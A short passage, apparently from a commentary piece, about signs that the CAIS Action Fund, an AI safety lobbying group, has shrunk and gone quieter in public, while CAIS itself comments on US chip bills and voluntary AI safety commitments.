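Only one name remains on the CAIS Action Fund's team page, its policy lawyers have left and Tallinn's support has dropped, which also suggests that the organisation has shrunk. When Marketplace covered the chip bills in December, the advocate it quoted on their chances was from the Alliance for Secure AI. One article proves little, but the bills were the Action Fund's main cause and were then at their most newsworthy.

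The Action Fund may still be lobbying, since a bill moving through committees and defence negotiations needs meetings more than blog posts, and one experienced lobbyist can hold many meetings. But it now says less in public, and CAIS has taken over some of the commentary on federal policy. On 29 September 2026, Trump published voluntary safety commitments signed by six AI companies, including Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks covered them in CAIS's newsletter two weeks later, while the Action Fund posted nothing.
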